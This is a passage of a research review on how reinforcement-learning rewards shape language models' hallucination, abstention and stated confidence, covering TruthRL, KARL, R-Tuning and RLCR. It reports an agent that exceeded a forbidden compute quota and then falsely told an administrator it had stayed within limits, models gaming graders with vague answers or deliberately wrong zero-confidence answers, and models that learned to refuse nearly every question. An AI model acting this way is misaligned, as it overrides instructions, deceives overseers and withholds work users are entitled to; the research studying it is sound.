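| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models refused far more often than before, including on factual questions, even though every unanswerable problem in training was mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also ended well above its starting 30% on UMWP, so training on the mix did more than reverse the earlier loss.

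The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed on mathematics. It needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. At 30%, its average refusal rate reached about 90%, with no clear loss of accuracy.

Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by between zero and five percentage points, but it fell further on AMC23. That set has only 40 problems, so a fall from 57% to 50% is about three problems, even though the researchers averaged eight runs. The smallest model lost ten points on AMC23 while refusing almost no unanswerable mathematics problems, so needless refusals may not explain the whole loss. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy for solvable problems, so it is unclear how many of the lost correct answers became refusals and how many became errors.

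Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems lowers accuracy on solvable ones more, because it makes abstaining more rewarding. Suppose a model cannot tell the two kinds apart. If a share u of the problems is unanswerable and the model answers solvable ones correctly with probability p, answering earns (1 − u)p on average and abstaining earns u. With u = 10%, abstaining earns more reward on average for any problem where p is below 11%. With u = 30% the threshold rises to 43%, and with u = 50% abstaining is never worse. Real models can partly tell the two kinds apart, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% when no training problems were unanswerable to 45% when half were.

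The 99% refusal rate on factual questions does not show that the models can tell which questions they can answer. Shi and colleagues included no answerable factual questions, only SelfAware questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The training also gave an abstention on a solvable problem the same zero as a wrong answer, so it did not reward models for admitting that they couldn't solve it. The models learned to recognise defective questions, which may or may not help them abstain when asked for a birthday they never learned.

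Some of the synthetic problems are also flawed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged 87% correct, though their judgments agreed only moderately. Some of the remaining 13% probably still had answers, and training then rewarded the model for refusing to answer them.

### OpenAI's o3 made more claims, right and wrong

A similar pattern appeared in deployed models in April 2025. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety document released with the models, compares their results with those of the older o1 (OpenAI, 2025). PersonQA consists of questions about publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA is the set of short factual questions described earlier. OpenAI does not state the denominator of its "hallucination rate". The table is based on the assumption that it is all questions, since the correct and hallucinated shares never add up to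 more than 100%. The unanswered share is the remainder.

| Model | PersonQA: correct / wrong / unanswered | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% / 16% / 37% | 47% / 44% / 9% |
| o3 | 59% / 33% / 8% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% / 48% / 16% | 20% / 79% / 1% |

OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones. On PersonQA, it answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This puts o3 ahead by 12 points on accuracy alone, but subtracting a point for each error puts o1 ahead by 31 to 26. OpenAI attributes o4-mini's hallucinations to its size, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more.

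These results fit the explanation that rewarding only correctness increases guessing, but they cannot confirm it. OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the comparison includes no model trained without it. The company said more research was needed to find the cause. Willison (2025) noted that PersonQA is an internal test, said he could find no further details about it, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

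The same document describes models giving false accounts of their own actions. In one test, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave an agent 100 computing credits and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation for its success. This is closer to a lie than to a hallucination, because the agent's own record contained the truth. Apollo had strongly nudged the models towards a goal, so the case does not show how often they do this in ordinary use.

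### Tracing the loss to a training stage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, omit needed details or leave the user's intention unclear. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers count any reply that avoids a definitive answer as an abstention, including a request for clarification. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

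Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining when they should. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did so about equally often, so more knowledge does not by itself make a model more cautious.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science, where they had received the most training. When a problem lacked a condition, they often made one up.

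Those two models, however, learned by imitating worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model (distillation), not from a reward. Tülu 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, provides better evidence about rewards. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, Tülu abstained more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but its abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Abstention fell in the next stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers in mathematics and instruction-following. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that a clear-cut reward for correctness has too much influence on how the model handles uncertain questions.

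### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Some reasoning models do answer more factual questions correctly. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. They grouped the models by training method. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

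| Reasoning training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models trained with the full sequence improved, including DeepSeek-R1, whose SimpleQA accuracy was 28.5%, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Companies usually use the full sequence for their flagship models, so this result counts against any general claim that reasoning training makes models less factual.

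Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model is guessing more, because it can rise together with the error rate, as o3's did on PersonQA. Yao, Liu and colleagues did not count abstentions, so their gains do not rule out more guessing.

Some of the losses are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. DeepMath-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, sometimes repeated one thought until it ran out of space and gave no answer. Repetitive reasoning appeared in 18% of its failures on SimpleQA, compared with 6% for a model with the full training sequence. The study compared finished models that also differed in data and training length, so it could not isolate the order of training as the cause.

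Li and Ng reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek. They rated 45.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular myths as truthful, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3. R1 also did worse on a Chinese counterpart to TruthfulQA and on HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a true and a false answer. Whether R1 looks more or less factual than V3 therefore depends on the test.

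Their broader claim that reinforcement learning greatly increases hallucination has weaker support. Four of the six pairs in their opening comparison contrast an ordinary assistant with a distilled model, and the largest drops come from those pairs. In their own results, OpenAI's o1 beats GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) still described the effect of full training sequences as disputed, citing these two papers on opposite sides.

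### Rewarding the reasoning steps

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and found that most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. They also argue mathematically that a 0-or-1 reward gives a model little to learn from on hard problems. If the chance of success is p, the variance of the training signal divided by the square of its mean is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 at p = 50% and 99 at p = 1%, so the model gets almost no signal except for rare large jumps. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal, so it keeps giving that answer.

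This explains why training may fail to correct an error. It does not show that training creates new ones, and it leaves abstention out.

Their remedy adds a factuality reward for each step. It splits the reasoning into sentences, and a checking model compares each one with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A supported sentence scores 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1. The total reward is:

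reward = correctness of the final answer (1 or 0) + average score of the sentences

For example, if a model reaches a correct answer in four sentences, of which two are supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted, the sentence scores average 0.25 and the total reward is 1.25. The method also adjusts the advantage sentence by sentence. If the whole attempt has a positive advantage, the words of the contradicted sentence get a negative advantage of the same size, so the model can unlearn a false step in a successful attempt. If the attempt fails and has a negative advantage, the supported sentences get a positive one, so the model can still learn from the true steps.

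Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions with this reward and about 8,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary reward. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, its HaluEval score from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its accuracy on school mathematics from 65.2% to 89.5%. Training on the same questions with only the answer reward did clearly worse on HaluEval, so the extra questions alone do not explain the gain. Responses stayed about as long as under ordinary training, which is some evidence against the obvious form of reward hacking, where the model pads its reasoning with safe facts.

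The method needs source passages for every factual training question. It still gives no credit for a final "I don't know", so it can make the reasoning more accurate without removing the incentive to guess when that reasoning doesn't produce an answer. More data did not help, and results on HaluEval were mediocre with either 4,000 or 8,000 factual questions.

### Reward or reasoning?

Shi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the reward. They trained two copies of each model with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, and both copies reasoned before answering. Rewarding abstention on a tenth of the problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on word problems from 8% to 85%. On the blackboard problem, a model trained with this mix reasoned that two quantities were unknown and then abstained. Together with the fall at Tülu's reward stage, these results make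 the reward the best-supported cause of lost abstention.

Distilled models also become less likely to abstain, although they are not trained with a reward themselves. They may have learned this from the solutions they imitate, which came from a model rewarded for correct answers. The length of the reasoning also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of one distilled model, s1.1, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens, without changing its weights. With more reasoning, the model solved more problems, but on unanswerable problems it abstained less often in UMWP and no more often in altered school problems. A second distilled model followed the same trend. Results for o1 were mixed, so longer reasoning does not reduce abstention in every model.

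Models often express doubt in their reasoning but leave it out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers. They also found that a system prompt listing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the latter. On such questions, the model doesn't act on its doubt when it gives a final answer, and a reward for correctness alone does not train it to do so.

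A model can reason at length and still decline to answer. OpenAI's later reasoning model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of SimpleQA's questions and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which almost never abstained. The two models differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show what OpenAI changed.

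## Can a reward teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Under a correctness-only reward, an abstention never scores higher than the other attempts at a question. Under a ternary reward, it can score higher than a wrong answer, because correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers get separate values, usually +1, 0 and −1. The idea grew out of an argument about what models learn when they imitate human answers.

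### Why imitation can teach a model to make things up

John Schulman, who led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke reported, argued in a 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make up answers. Goldberg (2023) recounts and extends the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct human answers. If the model learned the fact behind an answer in pretraining, it learns to use that stored fact. If it did not, it may memorise the new answer, which helps little with other questions, or it may pick up a general habit of producing a plausible answer whether or not it has stored one. The people writing the answers can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

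Leo Gao made a related point in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a human demonstrator becomes overconfident if the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident if the demonstrator knows less. Goldberg applies the same reasoning to training a small model on a stronger model's answers. The small model may learn to make up answers when only the stronger model knew the facts, and to decline questions that it could answer but the stronger model could not.

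In reinforcement learning, made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so Goldberg expects the model to learn to rely on stored knowledge or abstain. But it will learn to abstain only if an abstention scores better than an error. Goldberg suggests very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstentions and strongly negative scores for errors, and warns that this is "not easy to get right". A model may never produce "I don't know", so there is nothing to reinforce, or it may learn to say it too often. Both problems occurred in later experiments.

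A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that, in OpenAI's own results, the supervised version of InstructGPT made up less information than the version with RLHF. But those results came from tasks such as summarising a supplied text, and Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model must answer from memory. RLHF also rewards the answers raters prefer, which may not be true.

### What new facts do to a model

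In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They collected 170 answers to each of a large set of factual questions, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown to the model if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts, always supplying the correct answer. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes, it had learned few of them, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and did worse on new questions. With a training set of half unknown facts, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Across all the training sets, a simple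 formula fitted the results well:

accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The model answered every question, so each percentage point of accuracy it lost added a point to its error rate.

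The damage also extended to kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, training on the locations of obscure places could make the model worse at naming who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned to give answers that had no basis in its knowledge.

Forgetting could also explain part of the damage. When the training set contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on questions it had previously answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Overwriting stored facts could cause this drop even if the model had not learned a habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned names became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. That also looks more like interference between facts than a habit of guessing.

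### Relabelling unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the test questions right and 22% wrong, while the model trained on the real answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Long training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

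The relabelled model gave up 6.7 correct answers per hundred questions to avoid 34.6 errors, or about 0.19 correct answers per error avoided. This ratio can be used to compare remedies. Refusing questions at random would have lost 0.75 correct answers per error avoided (43/57), so the model was clearly better than chance at choosing what to decline. If an error loses L points, abstaining more often improves the score as long as the ratio is below L.

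R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a supervised method that relabels training data. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) implemented it by sampling 256 answers to each training question and changing the label to "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. Developers have to repeat this sampling for every model, because each model has stored different facts. The labels also stay fixed while training changes what the model can answer.

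R-Tuning can also make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Both groups ran R-Tuning as a baseline for their own methods, so its inventors might have got better results with it.

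### How the ternary reward works

Both teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives an answer a positive advantage if its reward is above its group's mean and a negative one if it is below. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead.

Two safeguards keep the updates small. Clipping removes any benefit from raising the probability of a good answer, or lowering the probability of a bad one, by more than about 20% in one update. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, as in RLHF.

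The table works out the advantages for three groups of four answers with the ternary reward.

| Group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 3 errors | −0.75 | 0.43 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 2 errors | −0.25 | 0.83 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 abstention, 1 error | +0.25 | 0.83 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

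An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right. Training encourages abstention in that case, which matches the 50% confidence threshold derived earlier for a one-point penalty. With a three-point penalty, the threshold rises to 75%, and the abstention in the last group gets an advantage of +0.15 instead of −0.30.

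Wei and colleagues say that every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourages abstention. The middle row is a counterexample. Training on that group makes both the correct answer and the abstention more likely, though it pushes more strongly towards the correct answer.

### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues, from the University of Virginia, Meta and the University of Washington, used a method they call TruthRL to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and on NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which they had not used for training. Questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require several facts. The models answered once from memory and once with retrieved documents, which for CRAG meant up to 50 web pages per question. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared the answers with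 reference answers.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with web pages:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt allowing "I don't know" | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLKF, preference training that ranks abstentions above errors | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
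| Correctness-only reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL more than halved the untrained model's error rate and raised its accuracy. Compared with training on the correctness-only reward, it produced 3.7 fewer correct answers and 20.1 fewer errors per hundred questions, or 0.18 correct answers lost per error avoided. Refusing at random would have lost about 1.5 correct answers per error avoided.

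TruthRL's reward taught both models to decline more often instead of answering wrongly, but only Llama also gave more correct answers on average, and only when it had documents to read. With documents, Llama's average accuracy across the four benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 44.4%, while Qwen's fell from 38.6% to 37.6%. When the models answered from memory, Llama's average error rate fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its accuracy from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and its accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%.

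Wei and colleagues also looked at the CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the models trained with supervised answers or the correctness-only reward got nearly all of them wrong. Guessing is easier on questions that name two candidates and ask, for example, which is larger. On these, the model's error rate fell from 39.8% before TruthRL training to 16.5% after, and it abstained on only 14.6% of them.

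Two additions to the reward helped little. The first labeled the questions that the model had failed in sampling beforehand and gave it +1 for abstaining on them. This raised the error rate on CRAG from 19.4% to 21.9%, which the researchers attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned. The second rewarded good reasoning as well as good answers and left the error rate almost unchanged.

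Training on new answers seems to matter more. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, with "I don't know" as the better one when the model didn't know the fact. The error rate stayed at 43.7%. Building new pairs after each round of training lowered it to 29.5% by the third round, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%.

### How a model can learn to abstain on everything

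Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that training with the ternary reward can fail. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, updating the weights after every 64, 128 or 256 questions. Accuracy dropped early in training in all three cases. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

They traced this to groups that contain only errors and abstentions. Early in training, these were the most common groups in which the reward affected abstention. Abstentions always get a positive advantage in these groups, and lowering their reward does not help because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of one abstention and three errors, the abstention's advantage is +1.73 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9. As the model abstains more, it has fewer chances to discover a correct answer.

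A bad grader can have a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based check, their model answered 3.6% of CRAG questions, all incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The check probably rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, so the model was almost never rewarded for answering.

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, changes the reward from question to question. The model writes eight answers to each question. Abstentions earn +1 if none of the eight is correct, and −1, the same as errors, if at least one is. Under this rule, the abstention in the group with one correct answer, one abstention and two errors has an advantage of −0.58, compared with +0.30 under the ternary reward.

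Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use KARL's changing reward and the other half use a reward for correctness only. Under the correctness-only reward, a group of sampled answers that contains only errors and abstentions has no effect on training. In the second stage, all questions use the changing reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

The mixture in the first stage matters. When that stage used the correctness-only reward alone, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no "I don't know" answers in the second stage for the reward to reinforce. Goldberg had foreseen this problem. When training used the changing reward from the start, the model answered 36.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 50.0%, making it more cautious than the standard version of KARL.

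### How many correct answers does an avoided error cost?

The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for Llama answering NaturalQuestions from memory. The exchange rate is relative to the correctness-only reward. The last two columns show points per 100 questions when each error subtracts one or three points.

| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost per error avoided | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
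|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 56.3% | 43.7% | none | +12.6 | −74.8 |
| Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 0.66 | +23.4 | +0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 0.50 | +26.0 | −7.4 |

Gao and colleagues say that KARL reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy. This is true compared with the untrained model, which got 38.7% of the questions right and 55.3% wrong. But the same model got 56.3% right when trained with the correctness-only reward, 13.6 points more than with KARL. With either KARL or the ternary reward, the model still chose when to refuse better than chance. Refusing at random would have lost 1.29 correct answers for each error avoided.

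KARL gives 7.8 more correct answers per hundred questions than the ternary reward, and 5.2 more errors. If a correct answer earns one point, KARL is therefore better when the penalty for an error is below 1.5 points, and worse when it is higher. For Qwen, the ternary reward does better even at a penalty of one point. It got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong, a score of +6.8, while KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, a score of +2.1. But the Qwen model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 83% of questions, and most users would probably find such a model useless, whatever its score.

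The ternary reward lost far more correct answers per error avoided in these experiments than in TruthRL's. On NaturalQuestions from memory, Wei and colleagues' Llama gave 3.6 fewer correct answers and 21.7 fewer errors per hundred questions than with the correctness-only reward, or 0.17 correct answers lost per error avoided. Gao and colleagues measured 0.66. They reran the method with a different training set and without letting the model reason before answering, so their figures do not describe TruthRL as Wei and colleagues trained it. The correctness-only models also differ, because Gao and colleagues trained theirs on NaturalQuestions itself. It is unclear how much each difference contributes, but a ternary reward evidently does not guarantee any particular ratio of correct answers lost to errors avoided.

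### When a lucky guess counts as knowledge

R-Tuning and KARL both treat a question as answerable if at least one sampled answer is correct. If a model guessed a birthday uniformly at random 256 times, it would get the right date at least once about half the time, and R-Tuning would then train it to state that date. KARL samples only eight answers, so random guessing would rarely produce the right birthday. But on a question with four options, eight random guesses would include a correct answer 90% of the time, and KARL would then penalise abstaining.

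Gekhman and colleagues' experiments suggest that an occasional correct answer is a poor sign of knowledge. They isolated facts that the model sometimes got right, but never with its most probable answer. Training for 50 passes on these facts alone lowered overall accuracy from 39.2% to 35.4%. Accuracy fell more with entirely unknown facts, from 37.5% to 25.8%, and hardly at all with well-known ones.

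KARL's rule also sets a confidence threshold, though the paper does not describe it that way. If the other seven attempts in a group all give answers, each correct with probability p, an abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. An answer earns +1 with probability p. These probabilities are equal at p ≈ 20%, so KARL rewards answering at much lower confidence than the ternary reward does. A 20% threshold corresponds to an error penalty of only a quarter of a point.

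The threshold falls as the groups of samples get larger. By the same calculation, it is about 32% with groups of four and 13% with groups of sixteen. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues' model abstained more with groups of four (56.8%) than with groups of eight (40.6%). Groups of sixteen made little further difference, so other factors must also affect abstention.

### Known answers, short questions and new subjects

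All these methods need training questions with known answers, and the questions must be hard enough. When Gao and colleagues used questions that the untrained model answered correctly about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Its training had included few questions it could not answer. Training on questions that the model initially got right about 10% of the time worked almost as well as training on the standard set.

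The grader must also recognise abstentions, or models can exploit its mistakes. Gao and colleagues found reward hacking when a judge model sorted answers into correct, wrong and uncertain. Their model learned to give ambiguous answers, which the judge could count as correct if they contained the right answer and as uncertain if they didn't. Gao and colleagues stopped this by first searching each answer for phrases such as "I don't know" and counting any match as an abstention.

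That check can still miss softer hedging. In one of their examples, KARL's model was asked what type of database Library Literature and Information Science is. It replied that it was "often a bibliographic or index database", and the judge marked this as correct. A model can therefore get full credit for a vague answer, so a lower error rate may partly reflect less definite answers. Gao and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

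Models trained to say "I don't know" also do so more often on new subjects, but they sometimes give far fewer correct answers there. After training on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward, Llama's error rate on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, fell from 43.9% to 4.0%, but its accuracy also fell, from 55.8% to 39.0%. With KARL, accuracy on the same questions was 57.7% and the error rate was 9.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the ternary reward lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 53.4%, while KARL lowered it to 62.5%. With TruthRL, accuracy on school mathematics rose slightly and errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

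Most of these tests use short questions with a single right answer. A longer answer, such as a biography, may contain thirty correct statements and two false ones, and a reward with only three possible values cannot represent that mix. Gao and colleagues list this as one limitation of their method.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tested other sizes on CRAG with web pages, and the benefit was smaller for the largest models.

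| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5% → 57.9% | 26.4% → 17.3% |

The larger models made fewer errors to begin with, so they had less room to improve, but the ternary reward still removed about a third of their errors with almost no loss of correct answers. The judge for these tests was Llama-3.3-70B itself, which might favour answers from the same model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, at least, two judges from other model families gave similar results.

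Wei and colleagues call the trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model competitive with OpenAI's GPT-5. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the Llama model made fewer errors than GPT-5 (21.0% against 28.3%) but also gave far fewer correct answers (50.9% against 65.1%). GPT-5 scores higher when the penalty for each error is one point, and the Llama model scores higher when it is three.

### Who should set the penalty?

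Wei and colleagues kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and varied the reward for abstaining. Each abstention reward implies a different confidence threshold for answering. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with web pages.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
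| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% lost about 0.15 correct answers per error avoided, while raising it from 50% to 75% lost 1.7. The theory predicts this increase because a stricter threshold makes the model withhold answers that are more likely to be right.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but their score subtracts one point per error, the same penalty the neutral reward uses in training. Subtracting three points per error instead gives the reward of +0.5 the best score. The better setting depends on the use. Someone writing a pub quiz may want the model's best guess, while a pharmacist checking a dose may prefer no answer to one with a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

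Gao and colleagues judge their models by a reliability score that combines accuracy, errors and abstentions, with no explicit penalty. A version of KARL that stayed in the first stage throughout scored 65.4, against 66.8 for the standard version, even though it got 31.4% of questions wrong instead of 16.7%. A developer who relied on the score alone could therefore overlook an almost doubled error rate.

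Both groups' prompts tell the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain, but don't state the penalty for an error. The developer's choice of reward therefore sets one level of caution for every user. Kalai and colleagues' open rubric, which states the penalty, would let that level vary, and GPT-5-mini's response to it shows that at least one deployed model can adjust its caution to the penalty.

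## Can a reward teach a model to state how confident it is?

If a model attaches a probability to each answer instead of abstaining, users can set their own level of caution. The pharmacist can ignore any answer below 95%, and the quiz writer can accept one at 30%. A 30% answer may also be worth looking up, and an abstention would have withheld it. Software can use the probability too. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains stated confidence so that a small, cheap model and a large one can share the work.

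### How to score a stated probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better. For an answer given with 80% confidence, the squared difference is 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error groups answers with similar stated confidence. It takes the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

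Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table scores three ways it could state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five answers (four right), 40% for the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The constant 60% is the calibrated but uninformative case described earlier. The last row has a lower Brier score because the score rewards both calibration and separating good answers from bad ones.

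### The reward behind RLCR

At MIT, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned the Brier score into a training reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

reward = correctness (1 or 0) − (q − correctness)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

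p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability is optimal. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also gets a higher reward by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. With p = 0.3, the model receives 0.09 on average if it states 0.3 and −0.40 if it claims certainty. A correctness-only reward averages 0.3 in both cases, which gives the model no reason to state one number instead of another.

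A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper, and so is a logarithmic penalty of −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. But the logarithmic penalty can outweigh the point for correctness. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model says so, its expected score is 0.3 + 0.3 ln(0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.7), or about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The model therefore scores better by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem below 50%.

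Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this failure "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Damani and colleagues had produced it in an artificial task, but not on real questions. In the artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% with RLCR.

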